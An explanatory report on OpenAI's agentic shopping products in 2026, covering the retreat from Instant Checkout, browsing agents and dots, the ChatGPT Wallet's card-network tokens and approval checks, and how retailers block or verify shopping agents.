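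This explanation makes sense for a store where people buy toothpaste, batteries and cat food together. The limit was also OpenAI's choice, because the Agentic Commerce Protocol could already carry several items in one order. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* says that if an order will ship in several packages, the store should combine them into a single shipping choice with one total for the buyer. But the limit explains much less at Etsy, where someone might well want a single vase. Etsy's sales were low anyway, so a shopping cart would probably not have been enough to save the feature.

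The lack of loyalty accounts may have had a similar effect. A regular customer of a beauty chain could lose points by paying in the chat, and a Walmart customer could lose the convenience of a saved account. Retailers cared about this. Walmart included account linking and loyalty among the first features of its ChatGPT app, and Sephora announced an app with its loyalty program. None of the retailers has published evidence that shoppers abandoned purchases for this reason.

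Out-of-date product information is another possible cause. Forrester called the lack of inventory planning a disaster, because ChatGPT might show items that were out of stock or that a retailer had never meant to sell there. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's retail push highlights AI's data integration hurdle* describes similar problems, such as confusion between "backorder" and "in stock," or prices split between several systems. In Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*, Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush says that it takes about a decade to make tens of millions of product listings consistent in real time, and that Google has already done it.

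The checkout's design limited the harm from old data in the feed. The store supplied the price for each order, so users would not pay an outdated one. They might instead tap Buy on an $80 pair of shoes and find that it now cost $90 or had sold out. That would be annoying, and users might stop trying after it happened twice. No retailer or analyst has said how often it happened.

The last explanation is that people like using ChatGPT to research products but would rather buy them somewhere else. The Information's source and a March 2026 Forrester survey both support this. Forrester surveyed members of its online research community in the US, UK and Canada who regularly used chatbots and similar AI tools. Of the uses Forrester listed, asking general questions and researching products were the two most common, and completing a purchase inside the tool was the least common.

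The survey is a flawed test of Instant Checkout because it included British and Canadian respondents, who could not have used a feature available only in the US. Forrester's article does not give the number of respondents or break the results down by country. The result may also partly reflect the shortage of merchants, which gave people few chances to use Instant Checkout.

Most US adults who use the internet weren't using ChatGPT even to research products. In a December 2025 Forrester survey of this group, 35% of Gen Z, 32% of millennials, 23% of Gen X and under 10% of older people had used it to search for products in the past month.

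Data from before Instant Checkout suggests that ChatGPT's users were less ready to buy than most online shoppers. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an academic study, used 12 months of analytics data from 973 online stores to compare more than 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT with 164 million purchases by visitors from other channels. According to Briefly's summary, *E-commerce sites see low sales from ChatGPT traffic, new study finds*, visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than those from any other channel except paid social media, although their conversion rate improved over the year. These visitors paid at ordinary checkouts, so the Buy button cannot have caused their lower conversion rate.

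By contrast, Digiday cites an estimate by the web analytics company Similarweb that 11.4% of visits from ChatGPT led to a purchase, compared with 5.3% of visits from unpaid search results. The academic study had the advantage of using data from the stores' own analytics accounts, but it credited each sale to the last link the shopper clicked. If someone chose a pair of shoes in ChatGPT on Monday and found the store through Google on Tuesday, Google got the credit. The method therefore undercounts people who research in ChatGPT and buy elsewhere.

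Habit and trust probably kept many of these people from using the Buy button. McKenzie pointed out that shoppers fall back on checkouts they already trust, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering. An Expedia executive told Modern Retail that travelers want to book with a brand that will help if something goes wrong. Expedia has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible.

Still, habit probably doesn't fully explain the weak sales. Both groups in Walmart's comparison started in ChatGPT, but the people who clicked through to Walmart's website bought more often. This may be partly because keener shoppers chose to click through, and partly because the chat lacked a cart. OpenAI pulled back before fully delivering one, so nobody knows how many more people would have bought in the chat if they could have combined items in a single order.

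## March to October 2026: checkout returns to retailers and OpenAI launches dots

After Instant Checkout ended at its main partners, OpenAI focused on helping people choose products and left payment to the stores. Over the next seven months, it also released agents that could use websites for people, though users often had to complete the payment themselves.

### Choosing in ChatGPT, paying the store

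Under the design OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, ChatGPT helps a person find and compare products, and the person then pays the merchant. OpenAI argued that web shopping is easy for people who already know what they want, but that people who are still deciding have to jump between tabs and read several lists of recommendations. ChatGPT was meant to save them that work.

Shoppers could now upload a photo of a chair, look through pictures of similar ones and ask ChatGPT to leave out any over $400. ChatGPT could also show the remaining chairs side by side with their prices, reviews and features. OpenAI began rolling out these changes that week to people on its free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

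OpenAI now mainly used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) to get stores' product feeds, rather than to connect to their checkouts. It added promotions, which retailers had complained were missing, and let stores send their data through companies they already used, such as Salesforce and Stripe. It also planned to add personalization, local availability and delivery estimates.

Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected to ACP for product discovery. These retailers had agreed to much less than Walmart and Etsy had under Instant Checkout, because a store that only sends a feed keeps its own checkout and its direct relationship with the customer. OpenAI's announcement did not mention a fee on the resulting sales. The connections show that big retailers wanted their products to appear in ChatGPT, but not that they would accept payment there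 or from an agent.

### How the shopper reaches the checkout

In the simplest route, the user clicks a product link in ChatGPT and goes to the store's website, where coupons and loyalty points work as usual.

Shopify's merchants got a version of this that keeps the shopper closer to the chat. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, described a video of Shopify's Harley Finkelstein demonstrating it. A shopper asks ChatGPT for a recommendation, and ChatGPT finds products through Shopify Catalog, the company's collection of its merchants' listings. To buy, the shopper pays in the merchant's mobile store, which opens in a browser window that slides up over the chat.

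The window appears only in ChatGPT's mobile app. On a computer, the store opens in a separate browser tab, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). In both cases, the payment runs through Shopify's checkout, and the order appears in the merchant's dashboard alongside its other sales. Merchants can also keep offers such as subscriptions and bundles, so a coffee company could sell a monthly delivery.

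Under this arrangement, people could find products in ChatGPT, but they bought them in the merchant's store. It was easy to mistake for Instant Checkout. On March 11, Shopify described it in an email to merchants by saying that buyers would be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT."

Instant Checkout had reached perhaps 30 Shopify merchants. Because Shopify turned the new channel on by default and merchants did not have to build anything, a Shopify executive could say in OpenAI's March 24 announcement that millions were "open for business in ChatGPT." The two figures measure different things, since a merchant could be open for business without ever appearing in a conversation or making a sale.

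The third route is a ChatGPT app, which gives a retailer its own space inside ChatGPT. Walmart introduced one on March 24. A shopper starts in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then moves into a Walmart environment that supports linked accounts and the retailer's own loyalty program and payment system. The app worked only in web browsers at first, and iPhone and Android versions were due soon after.

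For a regular Walmart customer, linking an account could fix much of what was wrong with the Buy button. Walmart knows who the customer is and can apply membership benefits. It also controls the payment step, so OpenAI's one-item limit no longer applies. But someone has to build and maintain the app, which is a reasonable investment for Walmart but probably not for a small candle shop. Modern Retail noted that Shopify's merchants did not need apps to take part.

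Most merchants' sales moved to their own websites, so OpenAI's statement earlier in March that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps" was misleading for them. Even Shopify had no plans for a dedicated ChatGPT app, according to a report by The Information that Modern Retail cited.

All three routes addressed retailers' main complaints about losing control of the checkout. They did less for shoppers, who might find shoes in ChatGPT and then have to type an address and card number into an unfamiliar store's form. OpenAI was already working on software that could fill in such forms.

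### Early browsing agents

OpenAI began working on agents that operate websites before Instant Checkout. It introduced Operator in January 2025, and Etsy was to be one of the first companies to use it, according to Digital Commerce 360. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. According to an OpenAI help page, it took screenshots of a browser running on a remote computer and used them to decide where to click and what to type. The user could take control of the browser to complete a step, then hand it back. The agent tried to resume the task from where it had stopped, but sometimes had to ask again or start over.

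OpenAI also built an agent into Atlas, its web browser. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalls that when the site's reviewers tested Atlas in 2025, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. That made the agent not much help with shopping, which can involve visiting several stores and waiting for pages to load. In July 2026, OpenAI began retiring Atlas and applied what it had learned to a new product.

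### ChatGPT Work and Codex

That product was ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that OpenAI introduced on July 9, 2026. It gathers information from a user's apps and files and produces documents, spreadsheets, slides and web apps. It can work on one project for hours by dividing it into smaller steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) suggests trying it on a budget analysis or preparation for a sales meeting. Users can also schedule tasks, such as checking a set of websites every morning and reporting what has changed.

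Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work uses its technology. OpenAI said in July that more than 5 million people used Codex every week, over 1 million of them for work other than software development. OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, which offered Chat, Work and Codex on every plan, including the free one. On the web and phones, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, then to Plus and Business.

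Both agents could use websites, though neither was designed mainly for shopping. ChatGPT Work has a "cloud browser" that runs on a separate OpenAI computer and keeps working after the user's own computer is off. In the desktop app, ChatGPT can also use a built-in browser or, with permission, click and type in other programs. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, a Chrome extension lets it work in the user's regular browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in.

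At first the cloud browser could not buy anything. According to the July version of OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in, use a password manager or complete a payment. If a site required one of these steps, the task stopped. For example, ChatGPT Work could find running shoes in stock at a nearby store, but the user had to buy them.

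OpenAI removed part of this restriction on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses, and a separate AI model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then enters a username and password in a form, which sends them directly to the remote browser and keeps them hidden from the agent. The agent can then continue in the account and return later without a new login until the session expires.

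The feature worked best with simple login systems when MacStories, a technology site, tested it (*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*). Notebookcheck was more concerned about the session that remained on OpenAI's computer afterward, because someone who steals a session can get into the account without the password or a second security code.

Payment was still awkward. The later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists making a payment among the actions that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm in the chat. It also warns that the browser may not support every transaction, so users may have to complete the last step themselves, and it tells them never to paste payment details into the conversation. OpenAI describes a similar confirmation before purchases in the desktop app that ChatGPT shares with Codex.

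These rules imply that an agent could sometimes place an order, most likely at a store where the user had an account with a saved card. The agent could sign in, fill the cart and ask for confirmation without handling the card number. A store the user had never visited would have no saved card. OpenAI had built a secure way to enter a password but had not described an equivalent for a card, so the user would probably have had to take over and type it in.

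### Wallet code in the Windows app

Also in August 2026, code for an unreleased wallet was found in OpenAI's Windows app for ChatGPT and Codex. Software companies often ship apps with unfinished features switched off, and people who examine the files can find these features before they are announced.

The discovery showed that OpenAI was working on a wallet about three months before it introduced one. It did not show whether or when OpenAI would release the feature, or which stores would accept it, and companies abandon many features at this stage. The code's location also revealed little about the wallet's purpose, because OpenAI had just combined Chat, Work and Codex in one desktop app and code found there could have been meant for any of them. The wallet first worked in a product that OpenAI had not yet announced when the code was found.

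### What dots do

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything." A user can give a dot a goal and leave it to work while other projects are under way. The dot learns its owner's preferences from feedback and sends updates and questions as it works.

According to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than the one ChatGPT Work started with, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. With permission, they can also work directly on the owner's laptop. Owners can contact their dots in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

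The main difference from ChatGPT Work is that a dot looks for things to do when nobody has given it a task. During this "proactive research," as OpenAI calls it, the dot can read the owner's connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

When a dot does act, a check called auto-review examines actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. OpenAI still tells users to review important work because dots make mistakes.

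Dots went first to subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans. Much of OpenAI's promotion focused on office work, such as scheduling meetings, though CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also mentions travel arrangements. OpenAI also previewed specialist dots for companies, each with its own identity and login details for a single job. It had tested some of them internally on procurement and invoice processing.

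According to Steele, dots could not shop until the wallet arrived in November. A dot might have made an occasional purchase earlier through a connected account, but it had no general way to pay. It could plan a trip and find the right flight, but then had to wait for its owner to come back and pay. This was a bigger problem for dots than it had been for a chatbot, because their main attraction was working unattended.

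OpenAI has since given dots a larger role in household spending. On December 2, 2026, it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a TV that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot detects the drop, reads the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

### Why browsing agents need less from each store

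An agent that can use ordinary websites reduces the need to connect each store to ChatGPT. This helps explain why OpenAI would return to payments so soon after giving up the Buy button, though this is an inference from how the two products work, and OpenAI has not given this explanation itself.

OpenAI needed a working connection to each store in Instant Checkout, although companies such as Shopify could build many of these connections at once. A browsing agent uses the store's existing checkout page for human shoppers, so it could buy from a store that has never dealt with OpenAI.

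This depends on the agent being reliable, which was doubtful when tasks in Atlas were stopping after a few minutes. By September 2026, OpenAI was much more confident. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, an article on OpenAI's site, Friar (2026) called GPT-6 Astra state of the art in computer use and browsing.

OpenAI came close to making the same argument when it launched the wallet, saying it was giving agents "a way to pay that businesses can accept with their existing systems." This contrasts with the feeds, servers and test environments that Instant Checkout required a year earlier, though OpenAI may not have intended the comparison.

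Instant Checkout had advantages that a browsing agent lacks. ACP sent the total as a labeled number, while an agent has to find it on a page that may also show a crossed-out price and an insurance offer. If a connection failed during an Instant Checkout order, ChatGPT could repeat the request without charging the customer twice. If a page freezes after an agent clicks "Place order", the agent has to work out whether the order went through, as a person would. Product feeds remain useful because an agent can shop more efficiently if the feeds already show which stores have the shoes in stock.

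A browsing agent still needs the store's cooperation. Stores had to join Instant Checkout to be included in it, whereas a store that doesn't want browsing agents has to turn them away, and some retailers ban them. OpenAI says on its cloud browser help page that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may still block ChatGPT, and that each site decides this for itself.

Allowing the agent onto a site can take much less work than building a checkout connection. OpenAI says sites hosted by Vercel, a web hosting company, need no extra setup, and customers of some security companies can allow the agent by changing a setting. So for many stores, the difficult part is deciding whether they want agents as customers.

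## November 2026: how ChatGPT Wallet works and which agents can use it

With ChatGPT Wallet, a user saves a card once. A dot can then pay at a store's own checkout with a substitute card number, as long as the user approves each order first.

### The $93 order again

The running shoes from the Instant Checkout example came to $93 with shipping and tax. With the wallet, the user asks a dot for running shoes under $100. The dot compares a few pairs, opens the store's website on its cloud computer and puts the shoes in the cart.

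If the user has an account at the store, the dot can sign in first. With permission, it can fill in logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A regular customer could therefore still collect loyalty points. Retailers had complained that Instant Checkout lacked this option.

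The dot then has to wait for the user to review the order and the selected card and pass a security check, such as Face ID. Many stores don't show shipping and tax until they have an address, so the dot presumably has to fill in most of the checkout form before it can show the user the $93 total.

Once the user approves the purchase, the wallet records it and the card network issues a payment token. The token's card number, security code and expiration date go into the store's payment page in place of the user's real details, and the dot places the order.

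The rest works much like an ordinary card payment. The store's payment provider sends the token's number to the card network, which looks up the real card and asks the issuing bank to approve the $93 charge. The charge goes on the user's card and earns the usual rewards. Neither the store nor the dot sees the real card number.

| Step | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a card | The card on file for ChatGPT, a new card or Link | A card the user has added to the wallet |
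| Filling the cart | ChatGPT sends the store the product's ID | The dot adds the shoes on the store's website |
| Finding the total | The store sends `9300` in a message | The dot reads $93 on the checkout page |
| Approval | The user confirms the order in the chat | The user also passes a security check |
| Who issues the token | The payment provider, here Stripe | The card network |
| What the token looks like | A reference that Stripe can match to a card | A card number, security code and expiration date |
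| How the store receives it | In a message from ChatGPT | In its normal payment form |

The most important difference is the token's format, which lets the dot use the payment form that almost every online store already has.

Approval with Face ID or a fingerprint is also much better evidence that the owner agreed than a tap on a button in the chat. Anyone with the user's phone or computer open, including a child, could tap the button.

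### What the approval record is worth

The approval record is most useful if the companies handling the payment can see it. Suppose the user approves black shoes in size 10 and the dot orders size 8. Both pairs cost $93 and come from the same store, so the issuing bank would see the payment it expected. Only someone who could compare the record with the order would notice the mistake.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, issuing banks and card networks do not routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was developing a way for them to access those details. ChatGPT Wallet launched six weeks after that article, and reports of the launch do not specify which companies can see the wallet's records or how long OpenAI keeps them.

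American Express is working on something similar for its own network, called the Intent Intelligence Framework. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), the framework is meant to verify what the customer wanted before an agent completes a payment, and to check that the purchase fits the customer's preferences and limits. This could be more useful than a record read only after a dispute, because it could stop the order for size 8 shoes before the store ships them.

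American Express is well placed to run such a check because it deals directly with both merchants and cardholders, but the agent or the store still has to send it the contents of the cart. It is unclear whether the framework already applies to purchases made with ChatGPT Wallet.

### The card networks' programs for agents

Card networks were issuing substitute card numbers, called tokens, long before AI agents could shop. Apple Pay uses them. The networks' newer programs adapt tokens to purchases where software fills in the checkout form instead of the cardholder.

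ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE) program. The agent finds products and prepares the cart, the cardholder approves the order, and American Express supplies the token and runs its own validation and risk checks (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). An order can therefore still fail after the cardholder approves it. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, called this an "early phase" from which American Express hopes to learn.

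**Visa Intelligent Commerce.** Visa agreed in June 2026 to build its payment tools into OpenAI's agent system. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would be able to set spending caps, limit which merchants an agent could buy from and decide when it needed their approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds.

Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Fortune that the company was changing its "whole token framework and data capture process" for the program. He was worried about cases where the customer's request is clear and the store processes the order properly, but something goes wrong in between. The order for size 8 shoes is an example. A token alone would not prevent this, which is presumably why Visa also wants to collect more data about each purchase.

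**Mastercard Agent Pay.** Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenized versions of consumers' chosen cards, so that people keep their payment preferences and rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard also has a commercial reason to want this, because it might earn nothing from a sale if the agent paid by bank transfer or from a balance held by an AI company.

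Mastercard and Visa helped build ChatGPT Wallet, but launch reports do not explain how much of either company's agent program it uses. The wallet's link to American Express's program is clearer because Gebb described the wallet as an ACE integration.

The wallet is also more restrictive than the plan Axios described in June, which was for agents to eventually buy things without the user manually checking out every time. At launch, every order requires a security check.

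### What limits does the token have?

OpenAI published detailed limits for Instant Checkout's tokens, but the wallet's limits are much less clear. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Newsroom America, Pogorelec and Constantin, 2026) describes what the wallet's token contains, but doesn't specify a maximum charge, a restriction to one merchant or a number of uses.

The network supplies the token only after the user approves a purchase, which suggests that each token is meant for that purchase. There would be less reason to wait if the token worked anywhere for any amount. But the network might instead reuse one substitute number for each card and change the security code every time, much as Apple Pay combines a fixed substitute number with a one-time code.

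The token's expiration date does not settle the question either, because checkout forms accept only a month and a year. If the user buys the shoes on November 20, the earliest expiration date the form could accept is November 2026, even if the network will reject the token after an hour. Any tighter limit has to be in the network's systems, where the shopper and the store can't see it.

Strict limits would be safer, but they could break legitimate orders. If a user buys shoes and a jacket from a store that charges for each item when it ships, a single-use token would pay for the shoes, but the charge for the jacket would fail. A grocery order could exceed the approved total because the store might substitute a more expensive brand. Instant Checkout mostly avoided these problems by selling one item at a time.

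It is also unclear from reports of the launch how the token works with subscriptions. If a dot buys a bag of coffee and the store saves the card for a monthly delivery, the token could keep working, which might charge the user for deliveries they never approved, or it could fail the following month, which might cancel a delivery they wanted.

The protection also depends on who enforces the limits. If the card network does, a thief who copied a $93 token for the shoe store could not spend it elsewhere. If only OpenAI's software checks the limit before requesting a token, that check could stop a dot from overspending but not a thief from using a stolen token. Users do know that the real card number is hidden and that they see the total before they pay. These protections are useful, but OpenAI documented more for Instant Checkout.

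### Was it the first wallet of its kind?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's real card details, requires a security check for every purchase, and preserves the card's rewards and protections. An earlier wallet would disprove this claim only if it did all of these things.

Most of ChatGPT Wallet's individual features already existed. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* listed Mastercard's Agent Pay and Google's Universal Cart among competing ways to shop with AI. Instant Checkout had also used tokens, but without a biometric check.

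ChatGPT Wallet is meant for an agent navigating a store's website. With Instant Checkout, the purchase took place in the conversation. PayPal's wallet also works that way in AI chats, including Perplexity, an AI search service, according to a PayPal guide.

The closest earlier product may be a toolkit that the payments company Crossmint (2026) launched on October 8, five weeks before the wallet. It lets AI agents check out online and pay with any card. The toolkit is for developers building their own agents, while OpenAI offers consumers a finished wallet. Crossmint also presents the toolkit mainly as a single integration, rather than as a wallet that requires a security check for every order.

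None of these products clearly meets all of OpenAI's conditions, so the claim may well be true as worded, but it is weak evidence that the wallet is a technical breakthrough. The wallet differs mostly in meeting the conditions together and in having the support of three card networks and a company whose chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI also plans to relax one of the conditions by allowing delegated purchases without a new security check for each order.

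### Who can use it

At launch on November 13, the wallet was available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who had dots, were at least 18 and held an eligible US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. Pro starts at $100 a month, so these subscribers were a small part of ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited group to learn from real purchases.

On December 2, less than three weeks later, OpenAI added dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan after testing them with some Plus subscribers in November. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the expansion to improved efficiency. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to lower the price, because Meta's Muse agent does some of the same work for free.

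Plus subscribers got access to dots first and the wallet later, but the wallet is only available to them in the US. Keverenge reports that US Plus and Pro subscribers can have a dot check out for them but must approve every purchase. A Plus subscriber in London can now ask a dot to find running shoes but can't use the wallet to buy them.

American Express confirmed the expansion for its own cardholders in an announcement that Apetrei covered on December 4. The rollout had started but may not have been complete. Eligible cards are US consumer and small business cards that American Express issues itself, so an American Express card from another bank does not qualify.

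Access to a dot does not guarantee access to ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI says dots are available on its Business Standard and Business Premium plans and enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise. But Keverenge mentions the wallet only for Plus and Pro, and Apetrei likewise describes an expansion from Pro to Plus. A small business card could therefore be eligible on its owner's personal Plus plan while the dots on the company's Business plan have no wallet.

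It is easy to get the wrong impression about ChatGPT Work and Codex. The short description that accompanies OpenAI's announcement presents the wallet as a way for agents in "ChatGPT Work, Codex, and dots" to complete purchases. The announcement itself says that the wallet will initially be available through dots. Reports from early December also mention only dots, and none gives a date for the other two. As of December 5, the position was:

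| Product | Status of ChatGPT Wallet | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Available, still rolling out to some Plus subscribers | Eligible adults in the US on Plus or Pro |
| ChatGPT Work | Named by OpenAI, with no reported date | No reported access |
| Codex | Named by OpenAI, with no reported date | No reported access |

Software projects often involve small purchases. Codex might need to pay for extra computing power to run a test, or for access to a weather service whose data an app displays. When Visa and OpenAI announced their deal in June, they said it could eventually support coding agents that buy such services, as well as payments of business invoices. Paying invoices would suit ChatGPT Work. Both uses would probably need different rules from a personal purchase such as shoes, since a company may want a manager to approve a payment that an employee's agent has prepared.

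### No fee for now

OpenAI is not taking a cut of wallet purchases for now, according to a CNBC report that Constantin cites. On the shoe order, the store therefore saves at least $3.20 compared with Instant Checkout and pays only the usual card processing fees.

Charging stores a fee would also be harder than it was with Instant Checkout. Merchants had to join Instant Checkout, so OpenAI could include a fee in the terms. A store that accepts the wallet may have no contract with OpenAI and may not know that an agent placed the order.

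OpenAI could still earn money by charging users, asking stores for a commission on sales it refers, or seeking a share of the fees that banks earn on card payments, as Apple does with Apple Pay. It already earns money indirectly if people pay for a subscription because of the wallet.

Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's product work on monetization and payments, told CNBC that the goal was to focus on merchants and network partners and build a good foundation. Her comment is consistent with OpenAI wanting stores to accept its agents before it charges anyone. The phrase "for now" suggests that OpenAI has left room to introduce a fee later.

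### The plan for delegated purchases

If a dot finds the shoes on sale at 3 a.m., it has to wait for its owner to wake up and approve the order, and the sale may be over by then.

Delegated purchases would avoid the wait. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI plans to have users approve limits in advance on the amount, category or time period, with stronger safeguards, including biometric checks. OpenAI has not given a date.

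For example, a user might let a dot spend up to $60 a month on cat food through June. The amount is fairly easy to enforce, because every charge goes through the card network, which could reject one that took the month's total to $65. Someone still has to decide whether a refund frees up part of the $60. The time limit is even easier to enforce, since the network could stop accepting the token at the end of June.

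A limit on the category of purchase is harder to enforce, because a card payment normally includes a code for the type of business but not for each item in the cart. A supermarket has the same code whether the dot buys cat food or a television. To enforce a limit on cat food, either OpenAI's software would have to check the cart before paying, or the store would have to share order details with the card network or the bank.

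Restricting the dot to certain stores would be simpler and might prevent more mistakes. The June plan for Visa and OpenAI included merchant restrictions, but summaries of the November announcement mention only amounts, categories and periods. OpenAI may have left merchants out because it was listing examples rather than every option.

Delegation would also make the approval record less useful. It might show only that the user allowed a dot to buy "running shoes under $100" during November. If the dot bought a $99 pair, the purchase would be within the limits, but the record could not show whether the user would have agreed to that pair.

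## Autumn 2026: which retailers let agents buy

A dot with its owner's approval and a valid payment token can still fail to buy the $93 running shoes, because the store's website has to let it in and the store's risk system has to accept the order. Some stores turn agents away by accident, because they set up their defenses before shopping agents existed. Other companies, including Amazon and United Airlines, have decided they don't want agents as customers.

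### How a store can block an agent by accident

A request to open a page on a large store's website often goes first to a content delivery network (CDN), a group of computers that keeps copies of pages close to visitors. The CDN usually runs a firewall that filters out unwanted traffic. Akamai and Cloudflare sell these services.

The firewall may stop a dot for the same reasons it stops a ticket reseller's bot. A dot works from a cloud computer rather than someone's home, and many dots may reach the store from the same few addresses. Mastercard's developer guide, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, lists other obstacles for agents on pages designed for people, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human) and limits on how quickly a visitor can make requests.

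A store can also block dots through a default setting. Cloudflare (2026) lets websites set separate rules for AI bots that index pages for search, collect text to train models, or act for a person in real time. Since September 15, 2026, websites new to Cloudflare have blocked the training and real-time bots by default on pages that display ads. A shoe store that is new to Cloudflare and has ads on its product pages might therefore block every dot, even if the owner only wanted to stop AI companies from copying the text.

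### How Web Bot Auth works

OpenAI's main remedy is Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot sign its web requests so that a site can verify who runs it. Older methods were weaker. Instant Checkout relied on a list of IP addresses, but Panero pointed out in *OpenAI Use Case*, slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), that lists of a company's addresses change often. A bot can also label its requests with a name, but any other bot can use the same name.

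Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys, which are long strings of data. OpenAI keeps the private key secret and signs requests with it. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the process, which would work like this when a dot opens the shoe store's checkout page:

1. OpenAI's browser adds three headers, or lines of extra information, to the request. `Signature` holds the signature itself. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and when it expires. `Signature-Agent` names ChatGPT's website as the sender.
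2. The store's CDN fetches OpenAI's public key from a directory on ChatGPT's website.
3. The CDN uses the key to check the signature. The check fails if someone forged the signature or changed a part of the request that it covers.
4. The store's own rules determine whether a verified request from ChatGPT gets through.

Akamai, Cloudflare and the bot-detection company HUMAN do the checking automatically, so their customers only have to change a setting. A store owner who searches for "ChatGPT Wallet" may not find that setting, because Cloudflare lists the traffic as "dots, OpenAI," while Akamai and HUMAN still use the name of an older product, ChatGPT Agent.

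Cloudflare also applies its label to the browser in ChatGPT Work, which suggests that a store can't use this setting to admit dots and block ChatGPT Work. This doesn't affect payments while the wallet works only in dots, but it could later.

The method can also fail inside the store's own network. If a server between the CDN and the visitor removes one of the three headers, the CDN can't distinguish a genuine dot from any other unidentified bot. OpenAI tells sites to check for removed headers if they still block its agent after allowing it.

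### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who is using ChatGPT, whether that person approved the order or whether the card is theirs. A thief who had taken over someone's ChatGPT account would also send requests with valid signatures.

The wallet has separate protections against this. Besides the security check on each order, the card's bank may ask for a code or an approval in its own app when someone adds the card, according to Park's (2026) post on a Korean developer forum, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*. But the store doesn't see those checks when it reads the signature.

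Verification also doesn't oblige a store to let the agent in. Cloudflare lets stores block verified bots as well as unverified ones, so a store can confirm that a visitor is an agent and block it for that reason.

Cloudflare wants to give sites more information about the person behind the agent. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, 2026), published eight days before the wallet launched, proposed a coalition to develop standards for this. Cloudflare's complaint, as Rijo (2026) summarizes it in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, is that a site often has information only about the agent but bears the cost when the person disputes an order or abuses the site.

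An existing identifier, the "Hashed User ID", partly solves this problem by letting a site act against one account behind a shared agent. If someone used a dot to test stolen cards at the shoe store, the store could block that user and keep selling to the others, provided that the company running the agent supplied the ID. If the store had only a signature, it would have to tolerate the abuse or block every dot.

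Card networks are adding checks on agents. Mastercard tells developers that payment networks certify agents and list them in a registry, where a store or its CDN can look up an agent using its Web Bot Auth signature. A match means the networks have vetted the agent and it follows their rules, so each store doesn't have to judge every new agent. A certified agent can still have a dishonest user, and Mastercard says a store's fraud protections stay active.

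### What OpenAI asks stores to do

OpenAI published its Commerce Partner Playbook for businesses on the day the wallet launched. In it, OpenAI asks stores to set their CDN or firewall to recognize Web Bot Auth and to work with their payment and risk providers to identify purchases by agents. The playbook also covers product feeds and business profiles in ChatGPT, as Constantin reports. It doesn't mention the Agentic Commerce Protocol, according to Park.

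According to Park, OpenAI also wants stores to check that their fraud-risk systems read the `Forwarded` header, a standard way for an intermediary to pass on where a request started, such as the user's IP address. Without that information, an order from a shopper in Ohio might appear to come from a data center in another state, which is the kind of mismatch these systems look for.

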